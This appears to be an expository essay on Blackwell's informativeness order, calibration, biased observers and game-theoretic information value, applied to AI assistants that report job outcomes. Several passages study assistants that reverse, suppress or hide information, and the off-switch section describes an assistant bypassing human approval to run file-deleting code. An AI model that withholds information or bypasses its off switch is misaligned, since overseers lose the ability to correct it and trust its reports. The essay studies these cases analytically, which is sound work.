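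Azar proposes delivering the signal and its certificate to the receiver without letting the sender see them first. The paper proves that any protocol achieving this is equivalent in cryptographic power to *secure two-party computation*, in which two parties jointly compute a result and each learns only their own output. In one version, the sender may refuse to take part after seeing the state, but only publicly and before the signal is drawn.

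This protection has two limits for an AI agent. The protocol doesn't verify the state fed into it, so someone still has to authenticate the evidence. Hiding the signal from the agent also achieves little if the rule is nearly deterministic, because an agent that knows the state can then predict the signal.

### Publishing the translation in advance

A stronger test removes the need to know the policy. Before the agent acts, someone publishes a garbling K that translates every signal the agent might send into one of the baseline's signals. The agent passes this *fixed-garbling test* if

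PK = P₀.

Here, one K has to work for whatever policy the agent adopts, whereas the ordinary test uses the same equation but allows K to be chosen separately for each policy, once that policy is known.

An observer who translates each signal with K and reads the result as honest gets exactly the outcomes they would have got under the baseline. This follows from the copying argument behind Blackwell's theorem. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's policy, and this holds even if they respond poorly to the translated signals.

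The observer also doesn't need to know which passing policy the agent follows. If PK = P₀ and P′K = P₀, then translating any mixture of P and P′ with K also gives P₀. Under the ordinary test, the baseline and reversed policies both pass, but mixing them can destroy all the information.

The reversed reporter fails if K leaves the words unchanged but passes if K swaps them, in which case the baseline reporter fails. The published translation plays the role that accepted meanings play in Sobel's definition of a lie.

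Requiring equality has a cost. An assistant whose check is right 90% of the time fails if K leaves the words unchanged, although its greater accuracy harms nobody. It would pass if K flipped one word in eight at random, but anyone who used that translation would throw the improvement away. A better design adds detail that K can remove:

| Signal | After success | After failure | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
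| "ok, verified" | 0.5 | 0 | "ok" |
| "ok" | 0.3 | 0.2 | "ok" |
| "error" | 0.2 | 0.3 | "error" |
| "error, verified" | 0 | 0.5 | "error" |

Dropping the word "verified" gives the baseline's reports. Someone who knows the whole table can get 0.25 per job instead of 0.2 by using the output only after "ok, verified".

The test does not cover how people react to the untranslated signal. Suppose an observer distrusts the unfamiliar word "verified" and reruns jobs reported that way, but still relies on a plain "ok". A plain "ok" now means only a 60% chance of success, so this observer loses 0.05 per job on average. The added detail could also be false, frightening or persuasive, and the agent would still pass because K discards it. A program could apply K and show people only the result, which would prevent these reactions but also remove any benefit from the extra information.

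One way to study such reactions is to measure the beliefs people form. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes people's stated beliefs, recalibrates them and compares the resulting distributions using the Blackwell order. But recalibration also corrects reversed beliefs, so people who took the reversed reporter at face value would score as well as people who took the baseline at face value, despite making much worse decisions.

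### Signals that state probabilities

If the assistant reports a probability of success instead of a word, its signals already have a clear meaning. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster *well-calibrated* if people can take its predictions at face value. The reversed reporter is not well-calibrated if it says "80%" where the baseline would have said "20%".

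Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is well-calibrated but useless. DeGroot and Fienberg therefore compare well-calibrated forecasters by *refinement*. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if randomly altering A's predictions can produce well-calibrated predictions with the same distribution as B's. They show that this ordering of well-calibrated forecasters is the same as Blackwell's.

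The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), shows the two requirements separately. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use its division into a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups. Lower is better for all three:

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
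|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, says 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Reversed, says 80% or 20% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Suppressing, says 80% or 20% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Suppressing, says 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reversal affects only the calibration score, whereas suppression worsens the refinement score, and stating the correct probabilities does not fix that. Foster and Hart also give a procedure that makes any sequence of forecasts calibrated as outcomes arrive, without losing the forecaster's expertise. An observer who sees the outcomes can therefore correct a misleading code without being told what it is.

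An agent can exploit a test that checks only calibration. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert whose forecasts a decision-maker believes as long as they match past frequencies. In the paper's weather example, the truthful forecasts are 80% and 20%. Exaggerating them to 100% and 0% fails the test, but blurring them to 60% and 40% passes. In the long run, the expert can produce whichever garbling of the truthful distribution of forecasts serves them best. Requiring the agent's forecasts to be at least as refined as the baseline's would rule out this kind of withholding.

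*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) combines the two requirements in one number. Its *informativeness gap* is the largest advantage one forecaster has over another for users who take forecasts at face value. It covers all decision problems in which each option's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. If both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the gap is zero exactly when the second is at least as informative as the first. In the job example, the baseline's advantage is 0.6 over the reversed reporter and 0.3 over the suppressing reporter that says "80%" or "20%".

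Taking a calibrated forecast at face value is safe only for people with no relevant information of their own. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, defines an expert as someone whose stated probability you would adopt unchanged, which makes sense if you think the expert knows everything relevant that you know. An observer who has good reason to be 90% sure of success before hearing from the assistant should not drop to 80% when it says "80%". If the assistant started from even odds, its report is evidence of success and should raise this observer's confidence to 97%. The observer has to know how the assistant produced the number to work that out.

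## What if the observer does not reason as the theorem assumes?

An agent can pass the informativeness test and still leave an observer worse off, even if the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. The theorem's guarantee covers observers who update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected payoff. People misjudge the strength of evidence and sometimes pick the worse of two options. Either mistake can make a report worth less to them than a garbling of it.

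### Reading too much or too little into a report

Suppose an observer gains 20 by using the output of a successful job, loses 30 by using the output of a failed one, and gets 0 by rerunning the job. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand. The observer should use the output only if the probability of success is at least 60%. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) uses these payoffs in two abstract examples that apply directly to job reports.

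An observer *overreacts* if a signal moves their belief further from the prior than Bayes' rule would. Take a reporter that prints "error" after two ninths of the failures and "ok" on every other job. After "ok" the true probability of success is 9/16, or about 56%, so a Bayesian reruns the job whatever the word and gets 0. The overreacting observer moves twice as far from 50%, arrives at 62.5% and uses the output. The expected payoff is then

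(9/16) × 20 − (7/16) × 30 = −1.875.

Since "ok" arrives on eight jobs in nine, this observer loses about 1.67 per job. With no report, they would have rerun every job and lost nothing. The reporter passes the test against a silent baseline, so passing does not guarantee even that a report is no worse than silence for this observer.

An observer *underreacts* if their belief ends up somewhere between the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Suppose one moves only half as far as they should, and an assistant sends three kinds of message:

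| Signal | After success | After failure | True probability of success | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" | 7/12 | 1/12 | 87.5% | 68.75% |
| "probably ok" | 5/12 | 1/4 | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| "error" | 0 | 2/3 | 0% | 25% |

The baseline prints "ok" for both of the first two messages. Merging messages is a garbling, so the three-message assistant passes the test.

After the baseline's "ok", the true probability of success is 75%, but the observer believes it is 62.5%. That is high enough for them to use the output, which gains 7.5 on average. The baseline gives "ok" on two thirds of jobs, so the observer's payoff is 5 per job. With three messages, the observer uses the output only after the plain "ok" and wrongly reruns after "probably ok". Using the output after the plain "ok" gains 13.75 on average, but that message comes on only a third of jobs, so the payoff is about 4.58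 per job. A Bayesian gets 5 per job from either assistant, because the extra detail never changes a Bayesian's decision.

The observer may not notice this loss. If they value each option using their own beliefs, the three-message report seems to be worth 1.46 per job and the baseline only 0.83. Whitmeyer proves that observers who judge value this way prefer more information in every decision problem exactly when their distorted belief is a linear function of the Bayesian one plus a constant, as it is here. Asking people whether they want more detail therefore won't reveal whether it helps them.

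### Which ways of updating are safe?

An *updating rule* assigns a posterior to every signal of every experiment. A rule *systematically distorts* beliefs if the observer's posterior depends only on the correct Bayesian posterior. For example, an observer who turns a correct posterior of 80% into 65% does so whichever signal led to the 80%. Whitmeyer calls a rule *Blackwell monotone* if a more informative experiment never lowers the observer's expected payoff in any decision problem. The observer chooses using the distorted belief, but the expected payoff is calculated using the correct one. The rule is *strictly* monotone if every strict increase in informativeness also raises the expected payoff in at least one decision problem.

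Whitmeyer's main theorem is that Bayes' law is the only strictly monotone rule among those that systematically distort beliefs. With three or more states, the only continuous rules that are monotone, strictly or not, are Bayes' law and holding one fixed belief whatever the evidence.

Plotting the observer's payoff against the true probability of success shows why. For a Bayesian with the payoffs above, the curve is flat at 0 up to 60% and then rises, so it is convex. For the underreacting observer, it stays at 0 until 70% and then jumps to 5. For someone who doubles every movement from 50%, it drops from 0 to −2.5 at 55%. These last two curves are not convex, because a convex curve cannot jump between its endpoints. As in Blackwell's theorem, more information is guaranteed not to lower the average payoff only if the curve is convex, so it can leave either of these observers worse off.

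The proof uses such jumps to rule out other distortions. Suppose a rule turns a correct belief x into a different belief y. Then there are two options that look equally good at y but not at x. If correct beliefs very close to x led to beliefs slightly different from y, the observer's choice could flip there and the payoff would jump. So every belief close to x must also turn into y. The same argument applies to each of those neighbours, so the region that turns into y keeps growing until it reaches y, the only belief in the region that the rule may leave unchanged.

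With two states, beliefs lie on a line, and a single point can stop the region from growing. For example, an observer might treat every probability above 70% as 70% and every probability below 30% as 30%, and get everything in between right. Whitmeyer calls this *extreme-belief aversion*, and with two states it is the only monotone kind of continuous systematic distortion. It is not strictly monotone, because this observer never benefits from splitting an 80% belief into 75% and 85%. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, and the region can grow around a single point, so it covers the whole interior and the observer never learns anything.

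Rules outside this class can be exceptions. Whitmeyer constructs one for two states, in which the limits on the observer's belief depend on the whole experiment. Let σ be the variance of the Bayesian posteriors divided by its largest possible value. With a prior of 50%, the observer keeps their belief within σ times 50 percentage points of the prior. For the baseline reporter, σ is 0.36, so the observer's belief after "ok" is 68% when it should be 80%. If the check were right 90% of the time, σ would be 0.64 and the observer's belief would be 82%. This rule is strictly monotone, and a version of it exists for more than two states.

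The drawback is that the observer reads the same signal differently depending on what else the agent might have sent. Suppose we rule that out by requiring that two signals lead to the same belief whenever their probabilities match in each state, and that an uninformative report leaves the prior unchanged. Then Bayes' law is again the only strictly monotone rule.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* reaches a related conclusion that is not limited to decision problems. It shows that, among continuous, one-to-one distortions, only those that transform the prior, apply Bayes' rule and reverse the transformation allow any ranking by payoff to match the garbling order. Whitmeyer notes that even these distortions can give information a negative value, so they offer no general protection.

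### One observer with one decision

Whitmeyer's theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that more information will sometimes hurt a non-Bayesian, not that it usually will. An engineer whose only decision is whether to rerun jobs may care little about losses in other decision problems.

Whitmeyer shows that, for one fixed decision problem, a systematic distortion is monotone only if the observer acts like a Bayesian who overlooks some options, except perhaps when the evidence rules out a state. With only two options, such an observer either chooses as a Bayesian would or always chooses the same option.

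In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study a researcher who collects data for someone else to act on, such as a regulator who applies a fixed statistical test. They give a condition that can be checked for a particular user of the data. If the user's action depends only on the correct posterior, more informative data never hurt if and only if the user's expected loss is a concave function of that posterior. This is the earlier convexity requirement on payoffs, applied to one known decision.

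They also find that more informative reports can be safe for a group even when they are not safe for each member. Suppose each observer uses the output when the true probability of success is above a personal cutoff, and the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. When the true probability is p, a share p of the observers use the output, so the average payoff is p(50p − 30). This is a convex function of p, although almost no individual observer's payoff is. More informative reports therefore never lower the group's average, provided that people with unusual cutoffs are no more likely than others to face failed jobs. Some individuals still lose, so the result is more useful to a developer who cares about the average than to one who promises something to each user.

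### How much can an observer lose?

Overreaction is far more dangerous than underreaction. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine a malicious party who knows how the observer updates but not which signal they saw. After the signal arrives, this party offers the observer a choice of bets. The observer can refuse them all and get 0.

Suppose an observer hears "ok" from the baseline reporter and becomes 90% sure of success, when 80% would be right. They are then offered a bet that gains 1 if the job succeeded and loses 6 if it failed. The bet seems worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to them, but it is really worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. They accept after "ok" and refuse after "error", so they lose 0.2 per job on average. Multiplying the stakes by a thousand would change none of their choices but would raise the average loss to 200 per job, and larger stakes would raise it without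 limit.

This works whenever some signal pushes the observer's belief outside the range spanned by all the Bayesian posteriors. After that signal, the observer would accept some bet that a Bayesian would reject after every signal.

No set of bets can give an underreacting observer a negative expected payoff. Suppose the observer is offered a single bet and accepts it after a signal that makes it a bad one. Their belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior, and the bet's value is linear in belief, so the bet must be good at the prior. By the same reasoning, whenever they refuse the bet, it really is bad. They therefore accept a bet that is good on average and refuse it only when it would lose. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the result to menus of several bets.

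An underreacting observer therefore keeps part of the informativeness test's guarantee. Having some information is never worse for them than having none, a result that Whitmeyer credits to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. If an agent passes the test, the most this observer can lose relative to the baseline is what the baseline was worth to them, whereas an overreacting observer has no such limit. In the three-message example, the underreacting observer lost 0.42 out of 5.

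Whether people underreact or overreact to information depends on the setting. According to the research that von Beringe and Whitmeyer review, people mostly underreact when they are told the prior and the reliability of the signal. Professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news. One explanation is that people underreact in simple environments and overreact in complex ones. If so, a one-word job report is fairly safe, while a long log from an unfamiliar system is more likely to cause overreaction, which is the harmful mistake.

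### Observers who prefer some beliefs to others

People also care about what they believe. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, divide the observer into two selves. The first updates correctly and then chooses a belief for the second, who acts on it. Payoffs can depend on the chosen belief as well as on the action and the state. If the first self can choose any belief, more information never makes the observer worse off, because the first self can still choose the belief it would have chosen with less information.

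A more informative assistant can leave an observer worse off when evidence limits their self-deception. Suppose an observer cannot believe in a state that the evidence has ruled out but can otherwise believe anything. Suppose they also have nothing to decide, and their payoff is their confidence that the job succeeded. The baseline reporter never rules out success, so they stay fully confident and get a payoff of 1. An assistant that always reveals the true result passes the test, but it forces them to accept every failure, which halves their average payoff.

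Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that more information is safe in every such problem exactly when ruling out more states never shrinks the set of beliefs available to the observer. The observer in this example violates that condition, but more information can harm them only if some signal rules out a state.

### Choosing with errors

Observers with correct beliefs can still choose badly. A common model of this is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an observer chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the option's expected payoff. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option. For any fixed β above 0, they make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

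Emmons and colleagues use this model to show that an assistant with no private information may still have a reason to hide things. A person has to run a command with one of two flags. Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The better flag is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse flag is worth 0. The assistant can show the person the full manual, which shows which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which leaves out by how much.

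With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4. With the manual, the person knows whether it is worth 1 or 7. For β = 1 the results are:

| What the person knows | Chance of choosing the better flag | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: better flag worth 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.928 |
| Manual: better flag worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Manual: better flag worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |

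The two manual cases are equally likely and average 3.862, so the person does better with the summary. A perfect reasoner would get 4 from either document.

In this example, the summary is better than the manual only for more reliable choosers, those with β above about 0.774. Below that, people often choose the wrong flag even when it matters a great deal, and learning that 7 is at stake prevents many of those mistakes. Above it, they would already get the important choice right, so they mainly learn from the manual when little is at stake, which makes them careless. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a single decision, information never hurts a Boltzmann chooser when β is small enough. But for every β there is some game in which every optimal assistant interferes with the person's observations.

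The convexity condition explains this pattern. If the first of two options is worth x more than the second, a Boltzmann chooser gets, on average, x / (1 + exp(−βx)) more than the second option is worth. This function is convex while βx lies between about −2.4 and 2.4, and concave outside that range. At βx = 2.4, the chooser picks the better option about 92% of the time. More detail about the size of the difference therefore lowers the chooser's average payoff if βx always stays above 2.4, and raises it if βx always stays between −2.4 and 2.4.

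Blackwell's argument relies on a better-informed observer being able to ignore the extra information and choose as if they had read only the summary. It fails here because a Boltzmann chooser's choice probabilities depend on how much they believe is at stake, so one who knows that only 1 is at stake can't choose as if they had read only the summary.

The most obvious reason to prefer a summary is that people misread long documents, but the model doesn't capture this. Its reader understands every page and errs only in the final choice. It is doubtful that people pick a flag they know to be worse 27% of the time because the stakes are low, so the example is more convincing as evidence that better information can hurt a noisy chooser than as evidence of how often it does.

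### A simulation with five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant hides options from a person. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees the first quality of each visible product and chooses among these products with Boltzmann errors. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and assumes 0.5 for the rest. It hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, starting with those whose seen or assumed second quality is lowest. The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

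In one set of runs the assistant could see the second quality of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01 the person chose almost at random, and the assistant's best policy was to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for the person. A random choice among all five is worth 1 on average, while the assistant's pick is worth about 1.21. As β rose and the person chose more reliably, hiding products wasted more of what the person knew, and the assistant did better by hiding fewer.

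In the other runs the person always chose the visible product with the highest first quality, and the assistant's private information varied. The expected payoffs at the two extremes can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

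An assistant with no private information only does harm by hiding products. One that knows the second quality of all five products should hide two or three, which removes the worst while letting the person use their own knowledge to choose among the rest. In the simulation, more private information between these two cases also favoured hiding more products, up to a point.

These results are weaker evidence for simplification than the manual example. The person gains because the assistant conveys what it knows by hiding items, much as in the software filter. When the assistant knows nothing, shortening the list does not help.

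### Should an agent be allowed to simplify?

The informativeness test can forbid a simplification that would help a real reader. If the manual is the baseline and the states are all four combinations of flag and value, an assistant that shows the summary fails because the summary is a garbling of the manual. If the summary is the baseline, an assistant that shows the manual passes, even though a reader with β = 1 does worse with the manual than with the summary. The assistant would still pass however much more detail it added.

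Choosing coarser states avoids part of the problem. If the only states are "flag 1 is better" and "flag 2 is better", the summary reveals the state completely and passes against any baseline. But the test then no longer protects someone who needs to know how much better one flag is, for example to decide whether to change a script that already uses the other.

The alternative is to let the agent simplify whenever this would help the reader. But the agent must then know how the reader reasons, and the test was attractive mainly because it avoided that requirement. In the flag example, a reader gains at most about 0.09 from seeing the summary instead of the manual, at β of roughly 1.3, while a reader with β = 0.25 loses about 0.34. An assistant that shows everyone the summary because it overestimates their reliability can therefore do much more harm than good. An agent with something to hide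 could also defend any omission by saying that the detail would only have confused people.

Some cases require a much more accurate model of the reader than others. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's experiments, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods for a sceptical consumer, who accepts it only if at least 80% sure that it is good. Under a policy that stopped inspecting once the manufacturer's own decision was settled, the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of batches, and the policy did worse than inspecting at random. A policy trained on the consumer's actual rule had a loss 36% below the best alternative.

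They also trained policies to choose which parts of a handwritten digit to measure for an image classifier. A policy trained for one classifier did worse with another, even though the two classifiers differed only in which half of the digits they had mostly seen clearly during training. In simulated drug trials, designing for the wrong one of two statistical tests reduced the expected benefit by less than 1%. They trained all these policies by simulating the user's rule many times, which is possible for a classifier or a written regulation but much harder for a person reading a log.

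An assistant can provide both documents, with the summary first and the manual below it. A reader who stops after the summary still benefits from it, and the assistant passes the test because it has only added to the baseline. But the test does not depend on order or emphasis, so an assistant that put the summary on the last page would also pass.

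## Does the guarantee hold when others react to what the observer learns?

The guarantee can fail when someone else's behaviour depends on how well informed the observer is. Blackwell's theorem covers a single person's decision, where the payoff u(a, θ) depends only on the option a that person chooses and the state θ. If a second person's choice b also affects the payoff, the payoff becomes u(a, b, θ), and b may change when the reports do.

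A better-informed observer can still garble their signals and choose as they would have done with worse reports. But this reproduces the old payoff only if everyone else behaves as before. Others have no reason to do so if they expect the observer to use the new information, and a promise to ignore it is hard to believe.

### News that prevents a bargain

Suppose two engineers, Ann and Ben, are waiting for a job to finish. Ann gets a bonus of 100 if it succeeds, and Ben gets it if it fails. The two results are equally likely. Each values wealth by its square root, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand that the winner will pay the other 50, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth √50, or about 7.07.

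Now suppose the assistant announces the true result before they have agreed. The winner then has no reason to share, so each has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain 25 would be worth the same, so each would give up as much as half of their guaranteed 50 to prevent the announcement. Eric Rasmusen's *Chapter 2 Information Slides* (2014) use a similar example, in which one of two workers will be fired and the other promoted, and advise them to cover their ears. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). The same announcement does no harm once the agreement is binding.

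Less precise news leaves room for some insurance. If the two trade on terms that are fair given the report, someone with probability p of winning the bonus can exchange it for a certain 100p, which is worth 10√p. Their expected payoffs are then:

| Public report | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Suppressing reporter | 6.93 | 6.98 |
| Baseline reporter | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| True result | 5.00 | 5.00 |

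Both engineers do better with the suppressing reporter than with the honest one, which is the reverse of Blackwell's order. This happens because the function 10√p is concave, so spreading out the posteriors lowers both payoffs. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proves a general version for competitive markets, where better information makes everyone worse off if total demand is the same as it would be if one person owned all the wealth.

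### When knowing more hurts the person who knows

Private news can cause the same harm. Suppose Ann alone learns the result before signing, and Ben knows that she has. Ann will sign only if she has lost the bonus. Ben can work this out, so he takes her willingness to sign as proof that he has won, and refuses to sign. They make no deal, and each gets 5. Learning the result leaves Ann worse off because Ben responds to her knowing it.

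The loss can occur even without contracts or risk aversion. In a guessing game, Ann guesses "success" or "failure" aloud, and then Ben does. If they say the same word, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the result, Ben contradicts Ann, and each gets 3 on average. If Ben knows that Ann has seen the result, he copies her, and each gets only 2.

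*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, the "maven", who has information that matters to the players of a game. The paper measures the maven's power by the set of outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information. An assistant that reports to several people is in a similar position, since it can affect what they do to one another without having a move in the game.

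Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that almost any pattern of gains and losses is possible: information can benefit both players, only the one who receives it or only the one who doesn't, or it can hurt both. This can happen even in coordination games, where one would expect public information to help. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe games with a single equilibrium in which the better-informed player earns less than the rival. The better-informed player knows more about the facts but may be less certain about what the rival will do.

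Many games have several equilibria, which makes it hard even to define the value of a change in information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that added noise can change the number of equilibria, so the value depends on which equilibrium one picks before the change and which one picks after it.

Extra information doesn't have to hurt anyone when one outcome is best for everybody. *Positive value of information in games*, a later paper by Bassan and colleagues, considers games in which, given the players' information, one feasible combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. Some equilibrium gives the players those payoffs, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives anyone more. Ann and Ben's bonus violates the condition because one can gain only what the other loses. Even when the condition holds, players can settle on a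 worse equilibrium if the game has one.

### Garbling when everyone has the same goal

People who share a payoff always have one outcome that is best for everybody, so Blackwell's result should carry over to them. But if each of them sees a different signal, "garbling" needs a new definition. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya supplied one in 2010:

- An *independent garbling* alters each person's signal separately, using unconnected random draws.
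- A *coordinated garbling* starts with one random draw that has nothing to do with the state or the signals. The draw decides which independent garbling to apply.

For example, a coin toss could decide whether a message is replaced with "unclear". The garbling is independent if Ann's and Ben's messages each have their own coin, and coordinated if one coin decides both.

The definition has to exclude garblings that use both signals together. Suppose Ann sees "ok" and Ben sees a blank screen. A rule that copies Ann's word onto Ben's screen uses only the original pair of signals, so it would count as a garbling of the pair, yet Ben would learn something new.

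The copying argument works for the permitted kinds of garbling. Under an independent garbling, each player can garble their own signal and then follow the old plan. Under a coordinated garbling, the old payoff is an average over the results of a shared draw, so at least one result gives at least that payoff. The players can agree in advance to act as if that result had come up.

### A better-informed person and a less deferential assistant

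When an assistant and a person share a goal, better information won't lower their expected payoff, but it can reduce the person's control over the assistant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that may take an action, such as running a piece of code. The assistant and a person each see a signal about the state. The assistant can then shut itself down, act at once and bypass its off switch, or wait for the person to approve the action or switch the assistant off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Like the assistance games discussed earlier, the model assumes that both know the rules and follow the best joint plan.

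If the assistant's signal adds nothing to what the person's signal reveals about the state, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always waits. If the person's signal adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never waits. The interesting cases are those where each signal adds something to the other.

In one example, the code deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

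| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the waiting that the code is modern, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

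Garber and colleagues call new signals more informative than old ones if the old signals are a coordinated garbling of the new ones. Under this definition, more informative signals never lower the best plan's payoff in any game of this kind, and no weaker condition guarantees this. The new signals are more informative *for the person* if garbling only the person's new signal recreates the old pair of signals.

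One might expect an assistant to defer more to a person who knows more, but the opposite can happen. In another version of the game there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should wait whichever type the code is, and the expected payoff is 1. When the person sees the full number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only with type B, for an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. Under the best plan, the code runs in every case except the one that loses 5, which is possible only if the person can infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is type B.

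The assistant may also wait less if it is less informed or can send more messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never does once it is allowed one extra message. Somebody who cares only about the expected payoff can accept a better-informed person or extra messages, since neither lowers the payoff of the best plan, but a less informed assistant may lower it. All three changes should concern somebody who wants the off switch as a safeguard in case the assistant's goals are not quite the same as the person's, because the model assumes that they are the same.

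More information can lower the expected payoff if the person doesn't treat the assistant's waiting as evidence about the code. Suppose version 1.1 instead gains 6 with type A and loses 5 with type B. A person who sees only the first digit rejects the code on both 1.x versions. The assistant runs type A itself and waits with type B, for an expected payoff of 13/6. If the person sees the full version number, they approve the code on version 1.1 because its average payoff there is positive, even though the assistant waits only with type B, which loses 5 there. The assistant's best response is then to shut down whenever it sees type B, which reduces the expected payoff to 10/6.

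### Several agents, one decision

Groups of AI models often settle a question by voting or debate. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen et al., 2026) shows that both methods yield a garbling of the models' pooled private information, since they can only process information the models already have.

They propose multiplying the models' probabilities instead. Suppose three assistants put the chance that a job succeeded at 90%, 40% and 40%. The majority verdict is that it failed. Starting from even odds, multiplying the odds gives 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4, or an 80% chance of success. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, this approach beat leading voting and debate methods.

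The multiplication is exact only if the assistants' evidence is independent given the true answer. If two of them read the same log and both say "90%", multiplying gives about 99%, although the second report adds no information. The conclusion that everyone should prefer pooled information also assumes that the group faces a single decision with a shared payoff. That assumption fails for Ann and Ben, who would rather not pool what they know about the bonus before they sign.

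### Beliefs that trigger a collapse

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* examines systems that people can destroy by losing faith in them, such as a bank facing a run. Its key assumption is that people abruptly change their actions when their shared belief crosses a threshold, and that actions on the wrong side of it can cause permanent failure.

In one example, users abandon a service, which closes it permanently, whenever they think it is less than 40% likely to be sound. If they start at 50% and hear nothing, the service survives. If the baseline reporter publicly reports on the service's condition, it reports "error" half the time, which lowers users' belief to 20% and closes the service. One in five of the services closed this way was sound.

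The paper's argument that full transparency minimizes the service's chance of survival works only when users' beliefs start on the safe side of the threshold. If their belief starts at 30%, the service is certain to close if the reporter stays silent. With the baseline reporter, users receive "ok" 38% of the time, which raises their belief to 63%, so the service survives in those cases. The paper's worked example of two investors also contains an error. The investors withdraw only after an unusually low signal, and the chance of such a signal in a healthy system falls to zero as the noise vanishes, whereas the paper takes it to be one.

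Irreversibility alone does not overturn Blackwell's theorem. A lone decision-maker who maximizes expected payoff is no worse off with extra information, even if one mistake would be permanent, because they could ignore the information. The reversal comes from holding fixed how people respond to beliefs and judging information by survival. A companion paper, *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026), accepts that the standard results follow from expected utility, but disputes that expected utility is the right way to evaluate strategies when failure is permanent.

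### Observers with opposed interests

An assistant can pass the informativeness test for each of two observers and still leave one of them worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben each guess a job's result, and each pays the other 1 if the other is right. Ann's expected gain is her accuracy minus Ben's. Under the baseline policy, the assistant sends Ann a report that is right 80% of the time and sends Ben nothing, so he is right half the time and Ann's expected gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per job. A new policy sends Ann a report that is right 90% of the time and sends Ben one that is right 80% of the time. Each report passes the test when compared with what its recipient had before, but Ann's expected gain falls to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

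This is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players also agree about the prior, each gains from knowing more, as *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* notes, and from the opponent knowing less, as *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) adds. But *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) shows that improving both players' information can't guarantee either of them a benefit in every such game. So no one can promise two adversaries that a public log will harm neither of them.

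This can happen even when interests are not fully opposed. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two rock bands must each choose to play today or tomorrow, and a storm will hit on one of those days. If only the first band knows which day, its expected earnings are $1.8 million and the second band's are $450,000. If both know, they both play on the sunny day and earn $1 million each. Giving the second band the forecast too raises that band's earnings but reduces the combined total.

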